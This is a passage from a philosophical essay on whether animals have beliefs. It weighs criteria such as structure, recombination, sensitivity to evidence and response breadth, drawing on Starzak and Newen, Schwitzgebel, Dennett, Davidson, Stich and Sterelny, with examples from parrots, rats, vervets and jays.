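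Requiring internal structure would exclude fear and arousal. A belief that there are worms under a certain stone has one part about worms and another about the stone. Fear needn't have such parts. Starzak and Newen's example of an animal with structured information is Alex, a grey parrot that could classify the same object by colour, shape and material.

Starzak and Newen's main example of recombination is a rat in a maze with eight arms. Rats can learn that if they find ordinary food in one arm in the morning, they will find chocolate in another at midday. They can also treat the maze as two separate systems of three arms each, with two arms left over. Starzak and Newen ask whether this might be mere know-how, and answer that the rat's information about the food can combine with different times and places. That seems plausible, but a rat that had learned only the rule might behave the same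 way. The evidence would be stronger if the rat learned elsewhere that chocolate melts by midday on hot days, and then stopped going to the second arm when the morning was hot.

Requiring sensitivity to evidence excludes the visual state that makes Julesz's dots look deep. The requirement can't be too strict, because people hold on to some beliefs whatever the evidence. It also can't be too weak, because a roundworm that stops approaching a food odour after finding no food has adjusted to something new, and few people would count that as revising a belief. The requirement is most useful in combination with the others, when an animal can revise one part of what it has registered and then use the result for several purposes.

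These criteria do not set a threshold for belief. For Starzak and Newen, flexibility measures how belief-like a state is, and it can vary between states of the same animal. They regard a vervet's representations of predators as closely tied to particular escape responses, but note that vervets use information about social relations in many different ways. Sterelny credits vervets with more flexibility in how they respond to eagles. Starzak and Newen also remark that it would be big news if frogs had beliefs, and that we shouldn't reach such a result just by lowering the requirements for belief.

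*The Lower Bounds of Belief* (2026), an abstract for a conference talk, adds that an animal with beliefs must have at least some representations with a language-like structure, and must form, store and update them much as people do. In a language-like structure, the order or role of the parts matters, so "the hawk is chasing the jay" differs in meaning from "the jay is chasing the hawk". The abstract cites evidence of logical inference in parrots, chimpanzees and baboons, and tentative evidence of abstract representation in bees.

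This condition excludes fear and probably the visual state for distance. It might also exclude an animal that kept all its information on something like a map, even if it used the map in every part of its life. Starzak and Newen resist this restriction. They argue that people often act on coarse, implicit beliefs, and that putting these beliefs into words changes their content somewhat. If we call those states beliefs in people, a language-like format can't be essential to every belief in an animal.

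The abstract defends its use of human belief as the standard by treating belief as a natural kind, a category that exists whether or not anyone has drawn its boundaries correctly. For example, people recognised gold by its colour and weight long before they knew what made it gold. Robust tracking and response breadth might likewise be useful signs of belief that don't define it. Counterexamples such as fear would then show that these signs can mislead, as other yellow metals show for colour, but not that they are useless.

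On this approach, researchers can also look for habits of mind that accompany belief in people. The abstract mentions effort justification, in which an animal values something more because it was hard to get, and the tendency to value an option less after rejecting it. Both effects concern how much the animal likes things, however, so they may be better evidence of its wants than of its beliefs. Success in tasks that involve another animal's false belief would be more relevant, although researchers disagree about what those tasks measure. According to the abstract, a species may pass some of these tests and fail others, which would leave the lower boundary of belief unclear.

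### Whether an inner state decides the matter

These proposals all assume that belief is a kind of internal state. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel instead holds, roughly, that to believe something is to have enough of the dispositions that people associate with that belief, including dispositions to act, speak, feel and think in certain ways. For example, a person who believes there is milk in the fridge tends to go there for milk, to say there is some when asked, and to be surprised if there is none.

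If this is right, one column of the table matters much less. A vervet that responds suitably to eagles in every situation could believe that an eagle is near, whether it has one state for eagles or a separate state for each distance. The grain objection would still apply to how the monkey's brain works, but not to whether the monkey believes anything. Response breadth would matter because it adds to the pattern of dispositions. Robust tracking would matter too, because an animal that overlooked a hawk on every cloudy day would have a large gap in that pattern.

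Dispositions can conflict, though. Someone may sincerely say that a glass floor is safe and refuse to step on it. Marley-Payne argues in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* that, because of such cases, belief can't consist in both its connection with speech and its connection with action. The theories he opposes give priority to speech and conscious judgement, partly because action can seem too crude to reveal an intelligent state. If those theories were right, no experiment that tested only what an animal does could show that it had a belief. If action has priority instead, such experiments are the right kind of evidence, but to count as a belief, a state would have to have effects that are intelligent in some way that a reflex isn't.

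As Starzak and Newen describe Daniel Dennett's position, we are justified in attributing beliefs to an animal if doing so lets us predict its behaviour, and we needn't make any claim about its internal states. This emphasis on prediction explains why response breadth seems so relevant to belief. We can predict what an ant will do once we know it has registered oleic acid, but knowing only that Harry believes the sun is shining doesn't tell us whether he will go to the beach for a tan or stay at home to protect his skin. On Dennett's view, the two properties would be good evidence that describing an animal in terms of beliefs is worthwhile, whatever internal mechanism produced them.

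Donald Davidson set a much higher standard. He held that a belief gets its content from its place in a pattern of other beliefs. On his view, a dog barking up a tree can believe there is a squirrel there only if it has endless other beliefs about squirrels and trees, most of them true, because "too much mistake simply blurs the focus", so it couldn't have just a few of these beliefs. *Davidson on Believers* argues against him, but explains that he granted animals cognitive capacities and denied only that they have propositional attitudes, such as believing or wanting that something is so.

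No animal in the table would meet Davidson's standard just by using more cues or having more responses. In 1979, Stich drew a more cautious conclusion from similar premises. He allowed that animals might have beliefs, but thought we couldn't say what those beliefs were, because we share too few other beliefs with them.

Starzak and Newen reply that no two people have exactly the same beliefs either. Suppose Davy comes home crying about his new teacher, and his mother says he thinks Ms. Sanchez is too strict. This explains his crying even if he doesn't know the teacher's name. We can give the same kind of approximate description of an animal's belief. The reply works well against Stich's worry, because explanation doesn't require perfect translation. It is weaker against Davidson, who could say that Davy already has a vast number of beliefs about people and schools. To answer him, we would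 have to accept that a web of beliefs can be small and its content correspondingly vague. That seems reasonable for young children, and there is no obvious reason to treat jays differently.

### Whether such states vindicate everyday psychology

Even if the two properties were enough for belief, it isn't clear what finding them in people would prove. Sterelny wanted to use decoupled representations to defend part of folk psychology against critics such as the Churchlands. In his 2004 discussion of the book, Stich objects that, as far as he knows, no critic had ever denied that people have such states, and he wonders whether Sterelny needed to spend three chapters arguing for them.

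Stich adds that the issue could hardly have arisen before Sterelny, because nobody had clearly distinguished decoupled representations from states that control particular behaviours. This seems too generous to Sterelny. Millikan had already contrasted pure descriptions with pushmi-pullyu representations, and Stich's own 1978 account of inferential promiscuity comes close to the same idea.

He offers a more charitable interpretation of Sterelny, that neither side had noticed a problem about how such states could have evolved. If Sterelny had found that they couldn't have evolved, defenders of folk psychology would have been in serious trouble. Finding that they could have evolved removes this problem but doesn't answer any other objection to folk psychology.

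One of those objections concerns representation. Sterelny had once thought that evolution could give a fairly simple explanation of what it is for a state to be about something. By 2003 he thought that minds relate to the world in many different ways, and that no single relation corresponds to "aboutness". He compared this to finding that "species" means one thing for plants and another for animals, which would not be a disaster for everyday biology. Stich asks whether this means that folk psychology has made a serious but not catastrophic mistake, and what exactly Sterelny thinks it gets wrong. This matters for the table too, because if a jay's memory of a cache and a warbler's response to an egg relate to the world in different ways, "belief-like" may not name a single thing that animals have more or less of.

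Stich's challenge is strongest for human beings, whose beliefs about umbrellas and buses have obvious response breadth. Even so, human minds could have turned out to be large collections of separate systems like the frog's. People have long disagreed about whether other animals have belief-like states, and a jay that reconsiders an old cache is evidence on that question.
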